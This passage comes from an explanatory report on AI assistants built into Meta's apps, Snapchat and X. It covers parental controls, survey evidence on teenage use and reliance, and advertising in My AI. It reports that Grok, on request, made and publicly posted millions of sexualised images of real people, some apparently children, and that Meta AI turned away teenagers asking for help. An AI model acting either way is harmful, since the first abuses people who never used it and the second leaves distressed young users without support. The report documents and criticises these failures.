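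The alerts do not improve the assistant's replies, which Common Sense Media had criticised. Meta separately asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenage mental health to review answers to hundreds of prompts. It is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending a conversation too abruptly. These changes respond to the finding that the assistant rejected requests for help, but Meta did not say what share of the answers the clinicians judged appropriate.

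#### The separate Meta AI app

On 5 October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the standalone Meta AI app. Parents who turn supervision on can see the topics their child discussed with the assistant in the past seven days but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). They can also switch their child from the 13+ setting to Limited Content. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the tools as global.

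A teenager has to install this app, so it is a chatbot they sought out rather than a built-in assistant. A parent can delete it, but the assistant remains in Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp.

The controls ask different things of parents:

| Control | On by default? | What a parent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13+ setting for the assistant | Yes | Nothing |
| Limited Content, extended to the assistant in July | No | Choose the stricter setting |
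| Topics in Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, from April | No | Turn on supervision, then look at the list |
| Self-harm alerts, from July | No | Turn on supervision; Meta then sends the alerts |
| Topics in the Meta AI app, from October | No | Turn on supervision there, then look at the list |

None of these controls lets parents turn off the general assistant. Meta's help page suggests only broader measures, such as limiting a teenager's total time on Instagram or scheduling breaks. Snapchat lets supervising parents turn off My AI. Meta's announcements of the topic lists and alerts do not mention WhatsApp, one of the apps in which Common Sense Media found the assistant unsafe.

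### Who should do the work

Meta argues that teenagers would lose something useful without the assistant. Mosseri and Wang mention help with difficult school subjects and with skills such as coding and graphic design. They say AI is meant to add to ordinary teaching, not to replace human contact. On this view, Meta should make the assistant safe by default, tell parents roughly how their children use it, and warn them in an emergency.

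Larry Magid, chief executive of ConnectSafely, a nonprofit that advises families about online safety, urged Meta to adopt the self-harm alerts. He considers them a fair balance between teenagers' privacy and parents' need to know. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* warns against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is. It argues that most young people have positive experiences with chatbots, so applying the same restriction to everyone would be a mistake.

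The argument applies better to a chatbot that young people chose than to one they were given. ConnectSafely cites a study of nearly a thousand people in which emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare and worrying patterns occurred among a small group of heavy users. That study cannot show whether including an assistant by default creates more heavy users. Meta has not published a comparison of teenagers with and without the assistant, so its claim that teenagers benefit from it also lacks direct evidence.

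Critics object that Meta leaves parents to manage a product they did not ask for. A parent has to know that the assistant exists, set up supervision and interpret a list of topics. Torney told the Senate that about seven in ten teenagers report using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents know that their children use AI. Those figures cover chatbots in general, and a built-in assistant may be even easier to miss because it is inside Instagram, where a parent checking the phone for chatbot apps would not see it.

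Meta expects a lot of parents. With the Cyberbullying Research Center, it provides 11 questions for them to ask, including whether their child has ever turned to AI because that felt easier than asking a person. The accompanying tips encourage parents to explain that AI confidently makes things up and that whatever their child types is stored as data. These are sensible suggestions, and some of the questions could reveal reliance on AI. But the advice helps only families who find it, and Meta could show teenagers the same warnings directly.

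A Common Sense Media petition asks Meta to turn the assistant off for all accounts belonging to minors. Failing that, it asks Meta to let teenagers turn it off themselves in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and to let parents do so for Teen Accounts. An off switch would help families who already object to the assistant, but they would have to use it themselves, and many people never change a preset. Only the first demand would protect a teenager whose parents do nothing, but it would also take the assistant away from teenagers who use it well, unless Meta allowed them to opt in.

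Meta has accepted stricter defaults for other parts of its apps. On 26 August 2026 it announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, worth about $18 billion and subject to court approval. The new protections include a default daily time limit that teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission (Meta, 2026). The AI assistant, by contrast, is on by default, and parents cannot turn it off.

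None of the protections on the list is specific to Meta AI. The daily time limit does not apply to direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. Meta does not explain whether a conversation with Meta AI counts as a direct message. If it does, a teenager who has reached the limit could keep talking to the chatbot.

The attorneys general may return to the subject. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who on the day of the agreement called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" to social media.

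## Grok on X: when the assistant acts on other people's posts

The controls on My AI and Meta AI cover a teenager's own conversations with a chatbot. On X (formerly Twitter), other users can ask Grok to alter a young person's pictures, so it can harm young people who have never written to it.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owns X. Grok has a public account on X, and anyone who tags it in a reply gets an answer that other users can read, while My AI and Meta AI mostly answer in private chats. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that 95% of 50,000 collected posts asking Grok for images were replies to somebody else's post. xAI also offers Grok through a separate app and website.

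In late December 2025 X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) reported on 26 December that users had no setting to stop others from editing their images and could only ask them not to, for example in their profile.

### The images of December and January

During December, users increasingly asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of those pictured were women, and some appeared to be children. Grok posted the results publicly. One woman wrote to it on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission," according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times report by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

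Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, about 14 times as many. The editing button was already available for part of the earlier period, so it cannot explain the whole increase. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that post. Image generation on X was also free at the time, within daily limits.

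Four groups of researchers and journalists estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, published one estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported another by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI).

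| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised (about 3 million); 0.5% sexualised images of likely children (about 23,000) |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, used to estimate the share of 4.4 million | At least 41% sexualised images of women (1.8 million) |
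| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked like minors, in any clothing |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | Images Grok posted during 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

The estimates differ mainly because the groups used different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and chose a conservative figure, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and counted swimwear and underwear as well as sexual poses. The two figures for minors are not comparable either, because AI Forensics counted everyone who looked young, whatever they were wearing.

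The figure of 3 million has little sampling error, because a random sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65% to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone puts the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. The researchers used an AI-assisted process to find these images and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18, so they may have missed older teenagers. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) relied on Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, which is a weaker check.

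The figures are not counts of victims, because one person may appear in many images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the requests or the original pictures, so it could not tell who had consented, which originals were already sexualised, or which images Grok had made without a photograph. But a large share of the images was evidently abusive. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a group that investigates online harm, found that 72% of a sample of 1,625 requests for abusive images concerned images of women.

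Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January.

### What happened when X changed the default

X restricted Grok in two steps. On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that no user, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that X also blocked users from generating such images of real people where they are illegal, which implies that the block did not apply where they are legal.

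AI Forensics, which has the best before-and-after comparison, found that about half of the Grok images in its late December sample showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

The subscription requirement probably does not explain that fall by itself. Before the change, verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images. Suppose Grok had been making 1,000 images a day, half of them of people in minimal clothing. If subscribers kept making as many images as before and asked for the same things as everyone else, 220 images would remain, and 110 of them would show people in minimal clothing. The number of such images would have fallen by 78%, but their share would still be half. A share below 10% means fewer than 22 of the 220.

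Something else must have reduced the share, and AI Forensics infers that X had introduced some safeguards. The low counts come from the two days around X's announcement of its technical measures, so X may have begun applying them before the announcement. The craze may also have been fading, or subscribers may have become more careful once regulators were watching. There was no comparison group, so nobody can separate these causes.

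Free users of X now had to pay for the feature, whereas people in the opt-in group of a default experiment can turn a feature on with a click. AI Forensics criticised X for making money from the restriction instead of removing the feature. Even so, X's change reached millions of users within days, without the people in the photographs having to do anything.

The restrictions were incomplete. The Guardian found on 16 January that some requests still produced sexualised images, according to Social Media Today, and AI Forensics found the same on 20 January. The restrictions also did not cover the separate app and website. When X introduced its subscription requirement, the app still let people make pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming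 majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It suspected that some of the people shown were minors. AI Forensics does not describe the conversations as a random sample, so they show what Grok would still make but not how often people asked for it.

Later reports suggest that the problem shrank but did not end. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such images on Grok. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). The New York Times found at the same time that X users were still sharing abuse material that authorities had already flagged, but that is a failure to remove uploads and is weak evidence about Grok. No later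 count uses the January method. Outsiders may struggle to produce one because X blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images on the site (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*).

### Why an individual opt-out is not enough

X later added a switch, without announcing it, that lets people stop Grok from modifying a picture they upload. The switch is off by default, users have to set it for each picture, and it was missing for pictures they had already posted. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* described it as easy enough to find, but Weatherbed disagreed in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos* and could not find it on the web version at all. In Weatherbed's tests for The Verge, it blocked only one of several ways to edit an image with Grok.

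Even if X fixed all of those faults, the wrong person would still control the switch. Whoever uploads a photograph decides whether Grok may edit it, and that is often not the person in it. A 15-year-old may appear in pictures posted by friends, a school or a football club. If there are 20 such pictures, and each uploader independently has a 90% chance of having turned on the protection, the chance that all 20 are protected is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Experience with opt-in settings suggests that the real rate would be far lower than 90%.

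Staying off X does not protect children, because other people can still post pictures of them there. AI Forensics' sample included images of people who looked younger than five, and children of that age have no account and no settings to change. A parent can end a child's conversations with My AI by turning it off through Family Centre, but no setting on the child's phone controls what a stranger or a classmate asks Grok to do.

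Comparisons of opt-in and opt-out groups miss this harm too, because the people harmed may not be users in either group. If a default brings in 400 extra users and 10 of them misuse the assistant against 5 classmates each, 50 people are harmed, and a survey asking teenagers whether they use the assistant could miss all of them.

Someone whose photo is edited with Grok may never learn that the edited image exists, whereas members of a WhatsApp group can at least see when someone brings in Meta AI, and can block it or leave.

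### Who answers for the images

X at first blamed the people who made the requests. Its first official response, on 3 January, warned that they would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. Musk initially refused calls to remove the feature and suggested that they were politically motivated. By mid-January, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

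Users who request such images bear responsibility, and police have arrested several people, in some cases after reports from X. Techdirt reported that xAI sued a user in July 2026 over abuse material made with Grok, while xAI itself faced lawsuits over the same kind of images. But Grok produced and published the pictures, so X's position is harder to defend than that of a site where people upload pictures made elsewhere. AI Forensics argues that xAI could have foreseen the misuse because users did not have to bypass any safeguards.

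Other tools could already make images like these, but their makers had not built them into a large social network where people could use them beneath the victim's own post. That is why Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, blames Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into X.

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating two days later. The ICO, which had investigated My AI, also opened an investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The two largest cases over X's duties as a platform are still undecided.

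Ofcom opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. On 3 February it concluded that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom then tested X and Grok with its own accounts and devices.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a separate fault Ofcom found, which in some circumstances let accounts without age checks see pornography. Ofcom has for now stopped examining X's specific duties to children, which concern what children see, without reaching any finding on them. It is still investigating how X protects children shown in sexualised images, because those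 images are illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and planned another update before the end of 2026.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. AI Forensics adds that X discussed generative AI as a source of risk but did not name its own chatbot. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

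If the Commission accepts that argument, operators would have to include built-in assistants in their risk reports. That requirement would not automatically apply to Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics said in January were outside the Digital Services Act.

A newer rule applies to the AI system wherever people use it. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that, since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The safeguards must be in place before anyone makes a request, so a teenager in someone else's photograph does not need to find a setting. Vergnolle doubts that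 Europe needed another law when the Commission had yet to enforce the existing one. The Commission's investigation of X was still open on 3 December.

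## How many young people use and rely on these assistants

Unlike Grok, which could harm young people who had never written to it, My AI and Meta AI mainly affect the teenagers who write to them, so it matters how many teenagers use them and how many come to depend on them. Surveys since 2023 have found that most young people in the US and the UK use some form of AI, but far fewer report using the assistants inside social apps. The closest studies of teenage reliance mostly concern chatbots that teenagers sought out.

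### What the surveys asked

The most detailed comparison of individual chatbots comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that 57% had used chatbots to look up information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

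Other surveys included younger children. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 86% had used some kind of AI and 67% had used a chatbot. The JED Foundation, a US mental health group, surveyed 5,500 school students of the same ages and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). In the UK, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reported that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, rising to 66% among those aged 16 and 17.

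The results differ most on how many young people use AI for company or comfort:

| Source | Who answered | Use for company or comfort |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Ofcom | UK, 8 to 17, published May 2026 | 11% as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9 to 17, March 2026 | 37% of AI users (about 32% of all the children) to discuss feelings or personal problems |
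| NPR, on the JED survey | US, 9 to 17, published October 2026 | Nearly two-thirds for schoolwork and also as a companion, or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed |

Wording probably explains much of the gap. Ofcom's phrase suggests something close to friendship, while JED's category is broad. One 17-year-old told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed, which could well count as use in distress.

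Pew's pollsters recruited teenagers through their parents, and so did the firm that ran Common Sense Media's survey, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). JED surveyed students in schools. Children may also be less open about private conversations when a survey reaches them through a parent, though none of these sources tested that.

Even the category of "companion" has no fixed definition. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) cites several surveys, including one by Common Sense Media in 2025, which found that most US teenagers had tried an AI companion and that a substantial minority used one regularly. The paper defines companions to include Character.AI, My AI, and general assistants that people use in the same way. A high figure for companions therefore does not mean that most teenagers have a chatbot with a persona, and it does not show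 the share for preset chatbots separately.

### Built-in assistants against ChatGPT

Pew asked teenagers about six chatbots by name. ChatGPT, which they have to seek out, was the most used, at 59%, followed by Google's Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. More teenagers used Meta's apps than its assistant, with roughly six in ten using Instagram, 31% Facebook and 24% WhatsApp. Even if every teenager who used Meta AI was also on Instagram, they would make up only about a third of Instagram's teenage users.

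Some differences between groups of teenagers suggest that Meta AI's reach follows that of its host apps:

| US teenagers | Use Instagram | Use Meta AI | Use ChatGPT | Meta AI users per 100 Instagram users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 to 14 | 44% | 17% | 51% | 39 |
| Aged 15 to 17 | 75% | 22% | 64% | 29 |
| White | 55% | 15% | 55% | 27 |
| Hispanic | 69% | 23% | 59% | 33 |
| Black | 82% | 32% | 65% | 39 |

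The percentages come from Faverio and Sidoti, and the last column divides one percentage by another. Meta AI is most popular in the ethnic groups where Instagram is most popular. The ratio of Meta AI users to Instagram users is higher among 13- and 14-year-olds than among older teenagers, as we would expect if younger users were more willing to try whatever an app offers them. But this is weak evidence, because the groups are small and some teenagers use Meta AI through Facebook, Messenger or WhatsApp.

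The pattern is similar for household income. Among teenagers in homes earning under $30,000 a year, 46% used Facebook, 23% used Meta AI and 48% used ChatGPT. In homes earning $75,000 or more, 27% used Facebook, 18% used Meta AI and 62% used ChatGPT. The difference in Meta AI use could be due to chance, but ChatGPT use was clearly more common in higher-income homes. A built-in assistant may therefore matter more to lower-income teenagers, who are less likely to use another one.

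Teenagers do not seem to favour Meta AI more than adults do. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 14% used Meta AI in February 2026. Among both teenagers and adults, about one person used Meta AI for every three who used ChatGPT.

The gap is far wider for the chatbot that young people use most. When Common Sense Media asked children to name, in their own words, the AI tool they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT and only 2% named an assistant from a social media company such as Meta, Snapchat or X. That 2% is between 20 and 25 children, so the true share could easily be 1% or 3%. The sample also includes 9- to 12-year-olds, who are too young for most of these apps. And the question misses teenagers who use My AI every week but ChatGPT every day.

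These low figures are compatible with a large default effect. Pew found that 3% of teenagers used Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, and 9% used Character.AI, both of which teenagers have to seek out. If Meta AI had been a separate product with a similar following, between 11 and 17 of every 20 teenagers who now use it would not have done so without the default. The real number could be much lower, because Meta could have advertised a separate app to an enormous audience.

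### My AI after 2023

Pew's list leaves out My AI and Grok, so the best US survey does not cover the assistant that once had the widest reach among British children. About half of online 7- to 17-year-olds in the UK had used My AI in 2023, and Research Live (2023) put the share among teenage girls at 75%.

Ofcom's later summaries give no separate figure for My AI, and its figures for AI in general do not form a consistent series. Ofcom's *Gen Z driving early adoption of Gen AI* reported in 2023 that 79% of online 13- to 17-year-olds used generative AI. In 2026 the figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, the heaviest users, was 66%. Between those years, Turner, writing for the technology site Digit, reported that half of online 8- to 17-year-olds used AI tools, more than the year before. A change in the questions or the sample is a much more likely explanation for the lower figures than a real fall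 in AI use among British teenagers since 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

Children still have plenty of opportunity to use My AI. Half of UK 8- to 17-year-olds used Snapchat in 2025, according to the Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 8-17 year olds recalled use of services in United Kingdom*, which draws on an Ofcom survey of 6,529 children. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) found that 8- to 14-year-olds spent an average of 45 minutes a day on Snapchat, nearly as long as on YouTube. These figures cover Snapchat as a whole, so they don't show whether My AI's share has risen or fallen since 2023.

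### Why being in the app has not been enough

The AI feature that children encounter most is the summary that now appears by default above search results. In Common Sense Media's survey, 75% had seen or used these summaries. Ofcom found that 53% of adults often saw such summaries, mostly without looking for them. Search engines show them without a request from the user, whereas chatbots such as My AI and Meta AI usually respond only when a user messages them.

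Young people also need a reason to write to an assistant. Teenagers mostly use chatbots to find information and do schoolwork, but they mostly open Snapchat or WhatsApp to talk to friends. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of the children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet, where they are less likely to have their social apps.

Chatbots have become easy to seek out. Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, whereas early social networks required them to create a profile. A built-in assistant therefore saves little effort, at least for teenagers who already know about ChatGPT. These teenagers would also have to break a habit to switch to Meta AI, much as contented Google users would have had to do to switch to Bing.

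Young people's enthusiasm for AI is limited. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's research arm, reports on a separate survey of 1,211 US children. In it, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of those users enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any type of screen media in the survey. Asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the children chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. The Institute suggests that young people may think of AI as a tool, much like a search engine.

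Surveys may also undercount built-in assistants. Pew described an AI chatbot to teenagers as something "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and Common Sense Media's list of examples included Grok but not My AI or Meta AI. Ofcom found that many children did not seem to distinguish between AI tools. Someone who typed a question into Instagram's search bar and got an answer from Meta AI might not remember it as using a chatbot. Counts of regular users are probably less affected, because a person who writes to My AI every night is likely to know its name.

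### Signs of reliance

None of the figures so far measures reliance. In Pew's survey, 16% of teenagers said they used chatbots several times a day or almost constantly, but Pew did not ask how often they used each one.

Common Sense Media asked children who used AI three questions about their reliance on it. It asked how hard a month without AI would be, whether they struggled to start or finish homework without it, and whether they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. The researchers counted certain answers as signs of dependency, and 29% of the children gave at least one such answer, while 4% did so on all three questions. Among children who used AI daily, 52% showed at least one sign.

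The 29% figure is generous because it includes anyone who would find a month without AI "somewhat hard". The survey's definition of AI also included search summaries and writing aids such as Grammarly, so a child who would miss Google's summaries could count. The 4% who reported difficulty in all three areas are more worrying, although they number only about 40 children.

Young people appear to rely on chatbots more for homework than for feelings. For schoolwork, 23% of children would ask a chatbot before any person, as would 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For feelings or personal problems, only 5% of children would go to a chatbot first, though the share was 14% among those who often felt lonely. Most would go to a trusted adult (56%) or a friend (32%). In Pew's survey, one teenager in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

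These answers are about AI as a whole. Only about 2% of the children named a social media assistant as the AI they used most, so the reliance Common Sense Media measured is presumably mostly on ChatGPT and Google's tools.

### What teenagers write about relying on chatbots

Three studies of posts on Reddit, a network of public discussion forums, describe reliance in more detail. The best known is *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the Character.AI forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "rely". They used a language model to pick out posts whose writers appeared to be aged 13 to 17, then checked these by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

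The researchers compared the posts with a common model of behavioural addiction, which has six components:

1. The activity dominates a person's life.
2. The person uses it to change their mood.
3. They need more and more of it.
4. They feel bad without it.
5. It conflicts with other parts of their life, or with their own wish to stop.
6. They go back to it after quitting.

They found examples of all six. The most common theme was frustration with one's own use, in 60 posts (19%). Writers said they felt attached to the chatbots in 43 posts (14%) and had quit and returned in 15 (5%). Teenagers described losing sleep, getting worse marks and neglecting friends. Many had started using the chatbots for comfort (39 posts described the chatbot as a way to cope and 24 mentioned loneliness), and others for stories and role play. Some cut down when they noticed the harm, when their offline lives improved,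 or when Character.AI changed in ways they disliked.

The percentages don't measure how common these problems are among Character.AI's teenage users, because the search terms selected people who were already writing about dependence. Someone who enjoyed the app for a month and lost interest would seldom appear. The researchers also relied on people's own statements of their ages, and one person applied the final set of themes. The study is still good evidence that some teenagers rely severely on the app, and of how they experience it.

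Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, started with a much larger collection of 895,600 posts from 260 forums and extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that appeared to come from teenagers. They used software to group the quotations by subject, then arranged the results into 53 topics. Teenagers valued the chatbots for comfort, for exploring who they were and for rehearsing relationships, but they also described chatbots replacing friends and disrupting their schoolwork. People felt guilt towards a chatbot, or grief when it changed, even when they knew it was artificial.

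In a test on 1,000 posts, the researchers' age filter was right about 95% of the posts it marked as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The larger sample still cannot show how common reliance is, because the researchers prioritized posts linking attachment with distress and told the software to look for passages about dependence.

Berkane and colleagues avoided some of this selection by searching general forums for teenagers and parents, where casual users and sceptics post too. They found 1,489 relevant posts in teenagers' forums and 139 in parents' forums, from January 2023 to July 2026, and used a language model to sort them by theme after checking it against human readers. Attachment or dependence came up in 19% of the teenagers' posts and 16% of the parents'. Sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content came up in 47% of the parents' posts but only 6% of the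 teenagers'. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'.

The researchers explain the difference by what parents can notice. A teenager who chats until three in the morning is visibly tired, and explicit messages stand out to a parent reading the log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend has no visible effect and looks ordinary in the log, so parents tend to miss the emotional support that teenagers describe most. The explanation is plausible, but the parents and teenagers on these forums come from different families. There are also few posts by parents, who are more likely to write when something has shocked them.

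### How little of this concerns built-in assistants

Berkane and colleagues also found that, of the 996 teenage posts that named at least one product, 619 mentioned Character.AI, 279 ChatGPT, 62 My AI, five Grok and one Meta AI.

The count exaggerates Character.AI's lead because the researchers included any post that mentioned a product made for companionship, but included posts about general assistants only if they described companionship, emotional support or something similar. They searched for My AI and Meta AI as general assistants, so ChatGPT is the fairer comparison. Pew's survey found about three teenage ChatGPT users for every Meta AI user, but here there were 279 posts about ChatGPT to one about Meta AI. Some teenagers may have written about "the Instagram AI" without naming it, but there is still no sign in the count that many use Meta AI as a confidant. The 62 posts about My AI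 are enough to show that some teenagers use it that way.

Many of the teenagers in the 318 posts were already lonely or distressed when they sought out Character.AI, so their experiences cannot show that a built-in assistant causes reliance. They do suggest what to look for in built-in assistants, which share some of the qualities these teenagers valued, such as being available at any hour. A built-in assistant could reach a lonely teenager who would never have searched for a companion. It could also make little difference if lonely teenagers find a companion anyway, or if a general assistant is too bland to keep their interest.

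Surveys cannot establish whether AI use makes young people lonelier or more distressed by comparing users with non-users. In Common Sense Media's data, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5, although most children in every group were fairly happy. JED found that students who turned to AI in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, told NPR that the data do not show whether AI contributes to the distress or distressed students are drawn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that preliminary findings by other researchers suggest that both happen.

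Following the same teenagers over time would show whether loneliness or AI use came first. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show trends but not whether a particular child became lonelier after starting to use AI.

Comparing similar groups with the assistant on or off by default would be a fairer test, as long as it included the people who ignored the assistant. If 5% of teenagers would come to rely on a chatbot with the assistant off by default and 7% with it on, researchers would need about 2,200 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than either Pew or Common Sense Media surveyed in total. An operator with millions of teenage users could easily run the test by introducing the assistant to some of them later than others.

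### Homework help and a private place to ask

The same surveys contain evidence of benefits. In Pew's, nearly half of the teenagers who used chatbots for schoolwork found them extremely or very helpful, and about one in 18 found them of little or no help. Common Sense Media found that children who struggled to concentrate on assignments were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56%, against 45% of other children). This could mean that AI helps the children who most need it, or that they use it to avoid practising what they find hard. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that 70% of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork and that nearly two-thirds of these hand over some of the thinking to it.

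Privacy is another attraction. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 57% of children who used AI had asked it about their health or body. Some teenagers in Berkane and colleagues' study found a chatbot less embarrassing than a person because it could not form an opinion of them. One said they had realised through a conversation with AI that what had seemed like bullying was sexual assault. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support.

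A little of this evidence concerns a built-in assistant. In their study of Character.AI, Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which younger teenagers often reported positive emotions after using tools such as My AI. Berkane and colleagues count such relief as a benefit, but in the addiction model it can be a symptom, since using something to improve one's mood is one of the six components. Critics of that model argue that heavy use of a technology is harmful only if it causes distress or disrupts daily life. To tell whether the relief is a benefit or a symptom, researchers would have to ask My AI's young users about their sleep, schoolwork and friendships as well as their mood.

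## What platforms earn from a built-in assistant

An operator can profit from a built-in assistant even if few young people come to rely on it. The operator can sell ads in the replies, use what people write to choose the ads and posts they see elsewhere in the app, and train its AI on the conversations. An assistant that answers questions inside the app may also keep users there longer, and users may stay with the first assistant they get used to.

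Snap and Meta describe in their policies how they use conversations for advertising and AI development. The evidence that assistants increase time spent in the app or attract users who stay is less direct.

### Sponsored links in My AI

On 12 May 2023, 23 days after it gave My AI to every UK user, Snap agreed a contract with Microsoft for ads in chatbot replies. The ads are contextual, meaning they are chosen to match the current conversation. Snap's *Ads in My AI* gives the example of a user who asks who makes the best electric guitar and gets a "sponsored" section for a guitar maker.

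When Snap's software detects that a user may want to buy something, Snap sends Microsoft the message and My AI's reply. According to the ICO, Snap also sends a user identifier, whether the user is under 18, and technical details such as country, operating system and IP address. The contract forbids Microsoft from using the identifier to profile users or target them with ads elsewhere. But a shopping request can also reveal personal information, such as a skin problem when someone asks for the best acne cream. The ICO had provisionally criticised Snap's early risk assessments for not making clear whether sensitive data reached its advertising partners.

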